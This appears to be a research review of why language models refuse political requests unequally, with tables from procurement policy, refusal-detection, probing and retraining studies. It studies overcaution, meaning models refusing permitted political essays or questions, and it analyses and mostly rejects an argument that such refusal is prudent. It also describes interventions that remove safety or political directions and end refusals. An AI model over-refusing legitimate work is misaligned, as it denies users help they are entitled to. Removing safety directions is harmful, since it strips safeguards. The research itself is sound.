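Later documents explain how agencies should check. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), the director of the White House budget office, gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies may ask a vendor what tests with political prompt pairs showed, what kinds of output its filters restrict, and what it changed to comply with another government's rules. Such changes could help explain why some models refused to criticize certain foreign governments in the Oversight Board's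 study.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, then drafted contract terms that addressed refusals directly. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a system "must not refuse" to produce output because of the vendor's discretionary policies, though vendors would not have to retrain a model to comply. According to the law firm Venable (2026), a revised draft in June dropped a reference to diversity, equity and inclusion but still barred vendors from intentionally building in partisan judgments, including through the choice of training data. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA issued its policy before formal rulemaking, and Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that it took effect on 19 October. Harper (2026) reports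 in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon issued its own purchasing guidance that month.

The effect of these demands on models is less clear. A company could respond by removing restrictions, or by having its model decline political questions from both sides. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes 2025 tests of seven chatbots on two political quizzes. Among the five mainstream chatbots, only Grok had moved noticeably to the right. Gemini consistently declined to answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined far more often than its predecessor. But the tests show little about the effect of the contract terms, because the quizzes asked for the chatbots' own opinions and the tests came before the March 2026 deadline.

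If a policy explains a gap in refusals, the gap should appear when the policy does and affect the subjects the policy covers. The Chinese models fit this pattern fairly well. But the models in *Hidden Persuaders* refused to list the negative effects of Biden's policies more often than those of Trump's, and the rules OpenAI and Anthropic have published don't favour either side in such a case. An unpublished rule could, but outsiders would struggle to distinguish its effects from those of a learned cue.

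### Positions a model cannot argue

Models might refuse some requests because they lack the ability to fulfill them. Kabir (2025) examined this possibility in *When Models Refuse*, using two small open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The study gave them 126 political statements and told them to respond as themselves, as a liberal or as a conservative, with or without arguments for one side. Llama often refused to respond as a conservative, especially on divisive social issues. Gemma took on both roles more readily.

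Kabir then examined the internal activity of the models with sparse autoencoders, which break it into many features, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts. On average, a political statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. When he pushed each model's internal activity in a conservative direction, Gemma gave more conservative answers, while Llama mostly refused more often.

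The most direct test was to switch off 71 of Gemma's political features. Gemma had almost never refused before, but afterward it refused often on most topics. Kabir concludes that a model can resort to refusing when it lacks the internal concepts to argue a position.

Removing 71 features could also have damaged the model more generally. Kabir mentions that the model sometimes failed to follow instructions afterwards. Switching off 71 unrelated features would help show whether the political ones matter in particular. The number of features may also depend on the autoencoders, which other researchers trained separately for each model on different collections of text.

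Inability also doesn't explain why a model would refuse instead of writing a poor answer, since language models often attempt things they do badly. Something must have taught Llama to refuse when it has this particular difficulty, and refusal training is the obvious candidate. If so, inability and a learned cue could both contribute to the unequal refusals.

The two explanations make different predictions. If a model can't argue a position, its arguments should be weak or inconsistent even when it doesn't refuse, and a more capable model should refuse less. Kabir found some of this inconsistency, since both models' answers varied more when they played a conservative. But inability probably doesn't explain refusals by today's leading models, because three of the four that Phan and colleagues tested could almost always slant their answers either way.

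### Scenarios a model does not believe

A model may also refuse one of two mirrored requests because it treats that version as unrealistic. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Poli-Bias*, which tested seven open models on legal questions about invented conflicts. In one scenario, Russian forces bomb an apartment building in 2028 and kill 106 Ukrainian civilians. In the mirrored version, Ukrainian forces bomb the building and kill 106 Russians. The models had to classify the act under the law, rate its severity, or argue for one of the countries.

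The main test had 600 such pairs for each model, all about countries in conflict or political tension. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Responses refused outright | Pairs with only one outright refusal | Pairs with the premise rejected on one side only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 22.2% | 18.0% | 22.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.1% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
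| Gemma-4-31B | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Qwen3.5-122B, MiniMax and GPT-OSS-120B refused about equally often, but GPT-OSS usually refused both versions of a scenario, while Qwen often refused just one. A model might reject the premise by answering that the events never happened or that one of the parties is not a country.

To test whether disbelief caused the uneven treatment, Abboud and colleagues told the models to assume that all the stated facts were accurate. Both Qwen models and MiniMax then rejected a premise for only one country less often, and treated the two countries more evenly. The researchers also moved the scenarios from 2028 to 2023. The models' training data covers 2023, so a model should find it easier to notice that an event didn't happen. Qwen3.5-122B's one-sided rejections rose from 22.3% to 27.8%. A habit of refusing requests that favour one country would not obviously depend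 on the year.

Disbelief explains other results less well. Of the 260 one-sided rejections across all seven models, 56 disputed a country's status rather than the facts. Whether Taiwan is a country is a political question, and deliberate policy could explain why the two Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, were especially uneven in scenarios involving China. MiniMax refused only one side in 7.9% of pairs but disputed the premise on only one side in 2.8%, so disbelief may not account for all of its refusals.

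The most direct test would be to have people rate how plausible each version is, which Abboud and colleagues leave to future research. They also point out that an accurate correction can still leave one user worse off, since the person who asks about the other version gets the full analysis. Fixing this would require training models to accept hypothetical scenarios rather than correcting a preference for one country.

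### Gaps that come from the counting

Researchers usually use a program to find refusals because they have too many answers to read. If the program makes more mistakes on one side, it can create a gap where none exists. Say a model refuses 5% of requests from each side, and the program finds all of those refusals. But it also mislabels 1% of the real answers to side B and 6% of those to side A as refusals, perhaps because answers about side A's candidate contain more phrases like "I cannot confirm". The measured refusal rates would be 6.0% for B and 10.7% for A.

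A refusal detector can be accurate overall and still make refusal rates look unequal if its errors fall mostly on one side. Abboud and colleagues' detector agreed with a second model, Claude Opus 4.5, on 96.5% of responses. If all the disagreements fell on one side, which supplies half of the responses, they could shift that side's refusal rate by 7 points. Pan and Xu's detector searched short answers for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot", and it agreed with human and model judgements more than 90% of the time. Its errors could hardly produce a difference as large as 60% versus almost zero, but they could produce a difference of a few points.

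If the detector causes a gap, the gap should shrink or disappear when people label the answers or researchers hide the names. Potter and colleagues hid the candidates' names from the detector and still found a gap in Biden's favour. Abboud and colleagues had Claude judge some answers again with the country names masked, and its scores hardly changed. Faulty counting is therefore unlikely to explain the largest gaps in these two studies, though it could easily account for small differences elsewhere.

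### Is controversy a fair warning sign?

All of these explanations assume that controversy has nothing to do with harm. Someone could reasonably object that it does, because political persuasion on a large scale can do damage. A misleading essay about immigration might change an election, while one about bicycle gears won't. On this view, public disagreement is part of what makes the harm possible, so a model is right to be careful when it detects disagreement.

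The objection is stronger because a popular chat model writes for millions of people, while a human speechwriter has only a few clients. Even a tiny effect on each reader could decide a close vote. Brookings notes research in which AI systems changed people's opinions through personalized conversation. The model usually can't tell whether a student or an influence operation is asking. Nobody can undo an election, but a student who is refused can still write the essay without help.

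The share of harmful requests could also be much higher than the share of harmful users. If 1,000 people each ask for one political essay, and a single influence operation asks for 4,000 through accounts that look ordinary, almost every user is harmless but 80% of the requests come from the operation.

This reasoning could even justify unequal refusals. Return to the 6% and 3% of requests that call for violence, and take an ambiguous request whose wording is eight times as common among calls for violence as among harmless requests. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is harmful are:

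- Side A: (0.06 / 0.94) × 8 = 0.51, a probability of 34%
- Side B: (0.03 / 0.97) × 8 = 0.25, a probability of 20%

A model that refused whenever the probability of harm was above 25% would refuse side A and answer side B, even though the requests otherwise matched. In this case, the political side would help predict harm among the model's users, so it would not be a spurious cue.

Caution of this kind can still be an error, because developers have already considered persuasion when writing their rules, as Anthropic's limits on political rhetoric show. A model that refuses an ordinary essay for a school debate is applying a stricter rule than its developer chose. If the developer adopted that rule openly, users could at least read it and dispute it.

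Whether a topic is controversial is also a poor indicator of whether persuasion about it is dangerous. The danger comes largely from deception and volume, and a model can often recognize both in the request itself, such as one for 500 posts by invented citizens. If someone running an influence campaign requests single essays from many accounts instead, the company that runs the model can look for accounts that behave alike, which a model reading one conversation can't do. GPT-4.1 also refused to repeat an encyclopedia article on abortion, and the risk of persuasion is little reason to refuse that.

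The danger of persuasion also doesn't justify refusing one side more than the other, because an essay for the Affordable Care Act can sway a reader as easily as an essay against it. The calculation with 34% and 20% does give a reason to refuse side A more often, but about two thirds of the ambiguous requests refused from that side would be harmless. Those users would lose help because of what other people on their side had asked for. A developer that promises to treat opposing views alike has ruled out refusing requests on that basis, even when the prediction is accurate.

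The model's prediction of how often each side's requests are harmful may well be inaccurate, because it comes from training data that may reflect where the developer found examples rather than what users ask. If the model then writes one side's essays and refuses the other's in millions of conversations, it influences politics on the scale that the caution was supposed to prevent.

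## How can a test show what a refusal responds to?

A model that refuses to write an essay against immigration could be reacting to the subject, the side it was asked to argue, an alarming word or a real risk of harm, and the refusal would look the same in each case. To find out which, researchers can change the request, examine the model's internal activity, or retrain it on different data. A test is weak evidence if it changes several possible causes at once.

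### Taking the politics out of a request

Yadav and colleagues built a dataset called PSP (Politically Sensitive Prompts) to separate political censorship from safety refusals. Half of its 3,600 prompts come from censored tweets in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia. For the other half, they took questions on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the Hong Kong protests, and used a language model to adapt them to the politics of other countries and make the sensitive point explicit.

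The researchers then had GPT-4o list the topics of each prompt and inserted them into a fixed question, "Can you answer questions about [topics]?" Because this question contains no harmful request, they count any refusal to answer it as censorship.

| Model | Original prompts refused | Topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% |
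| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 (70B version) | 25.8% | 11.8% |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% |

The drop in refusals from the first column to the second is weak evidence about the effect of politics, because the topic question removes the political point, any harm and the original task at once. "Can you answer questions about chemistry?" would also get fewer refusals than a request for bomb-making instructions.

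The remaining refusals are more informative, since almost nothing but the subject could cause them. But PSP has no matching questions about uncontroversial subjects such as bicycle gears, so we don't know how often these models would refuse the fixed question anyway. The 26.7% refusal rate for Llama 3.1 8B is also misleading because it leaves out the irrelevant or nonsensical replies, which made up about 87% of the model's replies to the topic questions. Only 3.5% of all its replies were refusals.

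### Changing only one thing

A minimal pair is two requests that differ in a single feature. Paired prompts, such as the two about the Affordable Care Act, are minimal pairs that differ only in political side.

Even a one-word edit can change more than the researcher intended, though, and models sometimes react to any edit. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, gave DeepSeek-R1 919 medical questions. Changing the patient's gender changed the model's answer 14.9% of the time, and rewording one sentence without changing its meaning changed it 14.1% of the time. The first figure alone would have looked like gender bias. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. When they compared those edits with rewordings that kept the meaning, only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect.

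The remedy is to also reword each request, changing about as many words as the swap does, and use the result as a baseline. The direction of the changes matters too. Suppose swapping the side changes whether a model refuses in 15 of 100 pairs, and rewording does so in 14. If the model refuses only side A in 8 of the 15 pairs and only side B in 7, the swap probably had no effect beyond that of rewording. If the split is 14 to 1, the model almost certainly treats the sides differently, even though the swap caused only one more change than rewording did. Yang and colleagues used direction this way to detect a small but real gender bias in a model that guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

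A baseline of rewordings doesn't help if the swap changes how harmful or believable the request is. Swapping the two countries in a war scenario can produce a version that a model treats as implausible, and moving a protest from Chile to Cambodia can put the user in danger. One solution is to have people rate both versions for harm and plausibility before the test and drop the pairs whose ratings don't match.

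The two versions also need equally alarming words, since a single word can cause a refusal. Zhang and colleagues recommend that all safety evaluations control for this. The instructions should match as well. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports that several models more often refused to judge whether a text was offensive when the prompt didn't press them to answer.

### Varying harm, controversy and side together

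A set of minimal pairs tests one feature. A crossed experiment varies several features independently, so that every combination occurs. For harm, controversy and political side, the requests could be for letters to three people: a dentist, a doctor who performs abortions, and an anti-abortion campaigner. Each letter is either polite criticism or an anonymous threat. These refusal rates are invented:

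| | No dispute (dentist) | Side A (to the abortion doctor) | Side B (to the campaigner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite criticism | 2% | 16% | 8% |
| Anonymous threat | 90% | 99% | 97% |

A regression separates the effects:

P(refuse) = β₀ + β₁H + β₂C + β₃S + β₄(H × C) + β₅(H × S)

H is 1 for a threat and 0 for polite criticism. C is 1 for a disputed subject and 0 otherwise. S is ½ for side A, −½ for side B, and 0 if there is no dispute. With this coding, the coefficients follow directly from the table:

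| Coefficient | Value, in points | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | 2 | Refusals of harmless requests on quiet subjects |
| β₁ | 88 | The effect of harm on a quiet subject |
| β₂ | 10 | The effect of controversy on harmless requests |
| β₃ | 8 | The gap between the sides on harmless requests |
| β₄ | −2 | How much harm changes the effect of controversy |
| β₅ | −6 | How much harm changes the gap between the sides |

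If a model uses controversy as a cue for refusal, β₂ should be above zero. The average refusal rate for polite letters on abortion is 12%, which is 10 percentage points above the dentist's 2%. If the cue is stronger for one side, β₃ should differ from zero. The coefficients can't show whether controversy and harm go together in the training data, because the experiment only observes the finished model.

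If β₂ were zero and the interaction term β₄ were large, controversy would make the model stricter only about harmful requests, which isn't over-refusal. A regression without β₄ would spread that effect over both kinds of letter, making it look like over-refusal. The β₄ of −2 in this example means very little, because the model already refuses 90% of threats to dentists and its refusal rate can't rise much further. Controversy multiplies the odds of refusal by about six for either kind of letter, averaged over the two sides.

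Comparing abortion with dentistry is not enough, because they differ in more than how controversial they are. A test would need dozens of subjects, some disputed and some not, with equally serious threats in each. Even then, β₂ would measure the model's behavior without explaining it, because a company rule against political letters would produce the same value as a mistake learned in training.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a crossed experiment on features more closely related to censorship. They wrote 216 political requests, all lawful and nonviolent, and varied whether each concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, whether it supported or opposed the government, and whether the user wanted to state an opinion or organize other people. Only the city names and the word for the government changed between places. The table gives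 the coefficients in percentage points.

| Change in the request | Four Chinese models | Four American models |
|---|---|---|
| China instead of a foreign democracy | +62 | +23 |
| Invented place instead of a foreign democracy | +5 | 0 |
| Organizing instead of stating an opinion | +30 | +7 |
| Opposing the government instead of supporting it | +18 | 0 |
| Extra effect of organizing against the government | −6 | +14 |

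For the American models, opposing the government made a difference when the user wanted to organize people, but not when the user only wanted to state an opinion. Without the interaction in the last row, the regression would have given a single effect of about 7 points for opposition, which would be wrong for both kinds of request.

The control with invented places shows that the models weren't just reacting to a new place name. Public disagreement can't explain the 62 points either, since people argue about the government at least as openly in Washington as in Beijing. But the 23 points for the American models may partly reflect danger to the user, because organizing a petition is riskier in China.

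Liu and colleagues also tested whether the Chinese models refused opinions because they mistook them for calls to organize. Three of the four models correctly labelled 95% of the critical opinions as not organizing anyone, and the fourth refused to do some of the labelling. Yet the four together refused 42% of requests for such opinions, so confusing the two is not a good explanation. The researchers list three other explanations that their experiment can't separate: developers' caution about the law, training data, and safety training that spilled over from other kinds of harm. A test of learned mistakes would need to isolate that spillover.

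Harm did not vary in this experiment. In a separate comparison, the researchers matched 58 harmful political requests with 58 other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for the political requests. But when they shuffled the labels "Chinese" and "American" among the eight models in every possible way, 24% of the arrangements produced a difference at least that large. Apparently no one has tried the full design, which varies harm and controversy together.

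### Refusals that never reach the count

Any of these tests can fail if researchers record the answers badly. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, examined the common practice in bias research of throwing away refusals before scoring the answers. They asked three small open models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. In one set of questions, they asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting a room to the person, and in the other, they asked what should be done, such as whether to help with housing.

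Only Llama 3.1 8B refused any questions. It refused 43 of 60 questions of the first kind about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. For the second kind, it refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans. The usual procedure would have deleted all 154 refusals, which were the clearest sign of unequal treatment by that model.

The researchers then put the refusals back and ran seven standard bias measures: two word lists, a toxicity classifier, and four language models acting as judges. None detected the gap in refusals, and several made the unequal treatment look smaller, because a polite refusal contains nothing offensive. Suppose a judge finds bias in 30% of the model's answers about North Koreans and 10% of those about Americans, a ratio of 3. The model refuses 70 of 100 questions about North Koreans and 30 of 100 about Americans. If refusals count as unbiased responses, the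 judge finds bias in 9 of 100 responses about North Koreans and 7 of 100 about Americans, a ratio of about 1.3.

One word list seemed to detect the gap, but only because it included "can", which the software found inside "I can't". A search for refusals that looked for "can't" with a straight apostrophe also missed 20 of them, because Llama sometimes typed a curly one. Leaving those out made the model appear to refuse the second kind of question 1.15 times as often for North Koreans, when the correct figure was 1.76.

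Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in the answers, with a third category for responses that open with a disclaimer and then answer. For politics, that category should also include soft refusals, which dodge the request. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models dodged 23% of the political requests, often by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. The measured gap between China and foreign places was much smaller in Chinese, and counting the dodges as refusals widened it, but it was still smaller than in English.

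A model can also answer every question but give only the approved view. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked several generations of Alibaba's Qwen models 16 pointed questions in Chinese about subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (party propaganda).

| Model | Released | Refused | Average slant of the answers |
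|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Between the last two models, the refusal rate fell from 25% to zero and the slant reached the top of the scale. Counting only refusals would have made the newest model look the most open. But the fall represents only four questions, and the slant scores may be too high. In a related task, Gemini labelled 43 answers as evasive in the party's favour, and a human rater agreed on only 14.

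Small samples can badly mislead. In an early test by Frank with eight pairs of questions, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot seemed to censor Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more often than matching Western ones. With 32 pairs, the gap was 9 percentage points.

### What a probe can find

Probes give a partial view of what happens inside a model between request and refusal, which tests of behaviour can't show. They are classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. Frank trained probes on nine open models using 48 questions, half about six sensitive subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Tibet, and half about comparable subjects elsewhere. The probes separated the two sets perfectly in every model.

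That result turned out to be uninformative, because probes also separated food from technology perfectly and still scored 100% after Frank shuffled the questions' labels at random. The probes could do this because a flat boundary can nearly always split a set of points into any two groups when the space has more dimensions than points. Even on a sheet of paper, which has only two dimensions, a straight line can do the same for any three points that don't lie in a row. Qwen3-8B represents each question as 4,096 numbers, so 48 questions are far too few to make the task difficult.

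A probe has to succeed on questions it wasn't trained on. With shuffled labels, accuracy on such questions fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Frank also trained probes on five of the sensitive subjects and tested them on the sixth. In the eight models he tested this way, accuracy averaged 94% to 100% at the best layer. He picked that layer after seeing the results, and some subjects had only two test questions, but most models did nearly as well across a range of layers chosen in advance.

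These models therefore represent something that the sensitive subjects share, but it may not be controversy. The Chinese government censors all of these subjects, and a probe could detect that instead. To look for controversy, a researcher could train a probe to distinguish abortion and gun control from uncontroversial subjects, then test it on immigration.

A successful probe also does not show that the information affects refusals. Frank reports that 01.AI's Yi-1.5-9B represented the difference too, but refused none of the political questions in English.

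Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, found a similar difference between what a model represents and what it writes. She trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's internal representations of 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to tell Republicans from Democrats. She then gave 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be", to the base model, which had only been pretrained, and to the finished chat version.

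The base version often continued in a partisan voice, sometimes left-wing and sometimes right-wing. The chat version gave balanced summaries, and its probe scores covered a range less than a quarter as wide. Tam then artificially strengthened features associated with partisan tweets. Strengthening one linked to attacks on Joe Biden made the base version call federal diversity programmes "a joke". The same change had almost no effect on the chat version's text, although it moved both versions' probe scores equally.

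Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place and cut its connection to the text. "Cut" may be too strong, because in her earlier work, pushing the chat version along the whole partisan direction did change its answers. She studied one model and measured slant rather than refusals. Still, finding partisan information in a model is poor evidence that the model treats the two sides differently.

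Her probe also responded to things other than politics. It placed nearly all of the chat version's neutral answers slightly on the Republican side. About two thirds of that shift was a constant that came from the tweets used in the analysis. Much of the rest came from a feature that responds to formal text with numbered points, a style more common in the Republican tweets.

### Comparing and removing directions

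If safety training taught a model to process controversy as harm, the model's internal activity should be similar for both. Frank compared them by calculating two directions. The political direction is the average internal activity for sensitive questions minus the average for the comparison questions. The safety direction is the same difference between harmful and harmless requests. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

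In models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Microsoft, the cosine between the political and safety directions was about 0.05 and never above 0.07. Yi's was also close to zero at most depths. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so the political and safety directions in these models are nearly unrelated. In the early layers of GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, the two directions were almost the same, with a cosine of 0.93, but the cosine fell to about zero in the late layers.

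The early cosine of 0.93 depended on the questions used to define the political direction. When Frank used a broader set, it dropped to 0.16, with a margin of error that included zero. The number of requests also matters. Yi's cosine was 0.83 when estimated from eight pairs of harmful and harmless requests, but at most 0.06 with 120 pairs.

The two sets also need to differ in only one respect. *Refusal Steering* (2025) learned a direction from 579 sensitive prompts about China that the model refused and 562 general prompts that it answered. These sets differ in both subject and response, so the direction could represent either. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) checked for this problem by labelling the subjects of its prompts. Politics and law appeared in all 11 of its refusal categories, so subject alone can't explain the differences between the categories' directions.

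An intervention gives stronger evidence than a comparison of angles. Frank changed a model's activity h at a chosen layer using the political direction v:

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

Setting α = 1 removes exactly the part of the activity that lies along v. In Qwen3-8B, refusals about Tiananmen mostly persisted at α = 2 and stopped at α = 8, where the formula reverses the part along v and makes it seven times as large. This result shows that v can control refusals, but it is weaker evidence that refusals normally depend on v.

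Frank reports that the intervention ended political refusals in every model he tried, while intervening on unrelated directions, such as one for formality, changed refusal rates by at most 8 points. Some of the models rarely refused even before the intervention; DeepSeek's refused only 2 of 48 questions. People checked four models' answers after the intervention and found that three models mostly gave accurate or partly accurate ones. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, began to confuse Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, so the direction used in the intervention apparently also carried facts about the subject.

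A single-subject direction reduced refusals much more than a general one. The Tiananmen direction reduced Qwen3-8B's refusals on that subject from about 100% to zero. A direction based on eight sensitive subjects together reduced refusals only from 24% to 18%. In a follow-up, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), the same model refused nine of 120 prompts in 15 political categories. The nine included all eight prompts about Tiananmen, the only subject it refused consistently. This pattern fits a habit tied to one subject better than a general reaction to political sensitivity.

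Political and safety refusals might share a mechanism even if their directions are nearly unrelated. Frank reports that removing the safety direction from Qwen3-8B also removed political censorship, although the cosine between the safety and political directions was only about 0.05. But when people read 48 answers produced at various strengths of this intervention, they still classed 35% as party-line refusals. Frank treats a shared mechanism as a hypothesis.

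Yadav and colleagues tried to erase the concept of politics from two models while leaving any harm in the request intact. They used 150 political prompts and 150 prompts about taboos to calculate what to erase. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of the original PSP prompts then fell from 63% to 15%, and OLMo's from 21% to 9%. This comes closer to isolating politics than the fixed topic question does. But the same procedure broke a guard model entirely, so general damage could explain some of the drop. Erasing an unrelated concept of similar size would have helped to rule that out.

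### Training again with one thing changed

Interventions can show which internal activity affects a refusal, but not how the model learned to respond that way. For that, researchers need to train copies of the same model on data that differs only in how closely controversy and harm go together. The total number of controversial requests should stay the same, because otherwise the copies would also differ in how much politics they had seen. One possible design has 1,000 harmful requests, all refused, and 1,000 harmless ones, all answered:

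| Training set | Controversial and harmful | Controversial and harmless | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 500 | 100 | 5 |
| Unlinked | 300 | 300 | 1 |
| Reversed | 100 | 500 | 0.2 |

The researchers would then run the crossed test on each copy. If β₂ were highest for the linked set and lowest for the reversed one, the correlation must have caused the difference, since nothing else varied. To test whether a cue can become stronger for one side, they would keep controversy balanced, take more of the harmful requests from side A, and measure β₃.

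The test should use disputed subjects that were not in the training data. If training on abortion and gun control raised refusals on those two subjects but not on immigration, the model would have learned to refuse those two subjects rather than controversial subjects in general. Repeating the test with gardening in place of politics would show whether controversy is an unusually strong cue for refusal or whether any subject would work as well.

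Apparently nobody has published this experiment for controversy. Xue and colleagues' retraining did not separate political requests from others. In the nearest attempt, *Safety for Whom?* (2026), López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering other political requests. They tested it on 1,539 pairs of requests, each with a harmful and a harmless version on the same topic. When they added similar pairs to the training data, refusals fell from 33% to 4% for the harmless versions and from 92% to 88% for the harmful ones.

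This shows that the choice of examples can greatly change how a model treats harmless political requests. It doesn't show that the correlation was responsible, because the training sets also differed in other ways. López-Ávila and colleagues say their comparisons don't isolate a cause. They also made the model refuse some political requests on purpose, not as a side effect.

The missing experiment would not be expensive for a small model, since this team used a single graphics processor. But it would only show what effect a correlation of a given strength can have. OpenAI or Anthropic would have to repeat it with their own training data to find out whether the same thing happened to ChatGPT or Claude.

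## How can training break the link without weakening safety?

Developers can try to reduce over-refusal without knowing exactly what caused it. They can change the training examples, the wording of the refusals, the reward, the training objective, or the finished model's internal activity. Whichever they choose, they have to measure refusals of both harmless and harmful requests, because a model can eliminate over-refusal by answering every request, including the harmful ones.

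### Harmless counterparts in the training data

The most direct repair is to train on harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones, as Xue and colleagues did with their 248 matched examples. López-Ávila and colleagues did this for politics in four steps:

1. They generated about 40,000 harmful political requests, working down from a topic to a subtopic to something a particular kind of user might ask.
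2. They instructed Qwen3-8B to refuse these requests and kept the replies that a guard model recognized as refusals.
3. They rewrote some of the harmful requests as harmless ones on the same topic and let Qwen3-8B answer them normally.
4. They trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the refusals. On harmless requests, the loss instead penalized any drift from the probabilities the model had assigned before training.

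Training on the refusals alone raised the refusal rate for harmful political requests from 9% to 85% and cut unsafe replies on three general tests of harmful requests from 26% to 0.1%. But the model also refused 74% of XSTest's harmless requests, up from 2%, although few of them relate to politics. Much of the apparent gain in safety may therefore have come from refusing nearly everything that looked suspicious.

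Adding about 5,000 harmless counterparts of harmful requests to the training data cut refusals of harmless political requests from 33% to 4%, while refusals of harmful ones fell by 4 points. For other harmless requests in the data, replacing another model's answers with Qwen's own, checked by a guard model, cut XSTest refusals from 15% to 5%, though unsafe replies rose modestly.

López-Ávila and colleagues did not compare left and right, but the method could in principle prevent a gap between them. In the earlier example with 400 harmful requests from side A and 200 from side B, rewriting every request would balance both sides automatically. Rewriting even a random tenth of them, 40 and 20, would give both sides the same likelihood ratio of 10, although controversy would still predict harm.

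The harder problem is deciding which requests are harmless. In this experiment, the model was meant to answer factual questions and write neutral summaries, but refuse requests for manipulation and some targeted persuasion. An essay against the Affordable Care Act could belong to either group. López-Ávila and colleagues regard that decision as a choice for whoever deploys the model, so a developer who wants such essays written would have to include them among the harmless examples.

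### Separating the requests before teaching refusal

Lu and colleagues traced over-refusal to a quantity, K, which is high when a model processes two requests in similar ways. Their fix, contrastive refinement, was published in March 2026. It is meant to lower K between harmful requests and requests that only sound harmful, before the model learns to refuse anything.

Lu and colleagues took 250 harmless requests from XSTest and 500 harmful ones from another collection. Training pushed the model's representations of the two sets apart at a middle layer and pulled those within each set together, with the strongest push on the pairs hardest to separate. They kept the later layers fixed. They then ran ordinary refusal training with the same 20,000 instructions and 1,000 refusals as before. They also prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that making the representations less similar at that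 layer lowers an upper limit on K.

For comparison, they trained other copies on the ordinary training data plus the XSTest requests. The table shows results on OR-Bench-Hard, which none of the models had trained on, and on 938 harmful requests.

| Model | Training | Harmless requests answered | Replies to harmful requests judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary | 72% | 72% |
| | XSTest requests added | 69% | 77% |
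| | Contrastive refinement | 83% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 34% | 95% |
| | XSTest requests added | 53% | 95% |
| | Contrastive refinement | 71% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 59% | 93% |
| | XSTest requests added | 59% | 91% |
| | Contrastive refinement | 85% | 91% |

Using the same 250 requests for contrastive refinement worked better than adding them to the data, and it lowered safety by at most 2 points. Llama did lose some knowledge, with its accuracy on one set of science questions falling from 45% to 39%. A judge model preferred the refined Llama's answers to the ordinary version's only 46% of the time.

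The method has not been tested on political topics. One of the five sets of harmful requests in its safety test covers controversial topics, and any refusal in that set counts as safe, so a model that was wary of controversy could score well on it.

Contrastive refinement could also make a model rely more on a spurious cue. Training separates the two sets of requests by whatever distinguishes them, so if most of the political requests were in the harmful set, the model might learn to separate political requests from all others. A version of the method for political requests would need each set to include requests from both sides of the same disputes.

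### Explaining instead of refusing

The replies used in refusal training often open with a stock refusal and then explain the danger. Kim and Kim had a larger model split each reply in a safety dataset into these two parts, then trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on different combinations, including the explanation without the refusal.

| Training replies to harmful requests | XSTest harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered, AdvBench | Harmful requests answered, MaliciousInstruct |
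|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| The same, with 15 different refusal wordings | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| Explanation, then stock refusal | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Explanation only, kept general | 66% | 3% | 2% |
| Explanation only, naming the act | 80% | 4% | 5% |

The last two rows differ in how specific the explanation is. For a request about making fake banknotes, the general version begins by calling "this kind of behavior" illegal, while the specific version names counterfeiting money. Naming the act led the model to answer 14 more of every 100 harmless requests, but it also answered harmful requests slightly more often.

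Mistral-7B showed a similar pattern. It answered 75% of XSTest's harmless requests after training on explanations alone, compared with 49% after training on refusals followed by explanations. It also answered more harmful requests, rising from 1% to 4% on one set and from 0% to 6% on the other. On four tests that include attempts to trick a model into helping, removing the stock refusal made almost no difference to either model.

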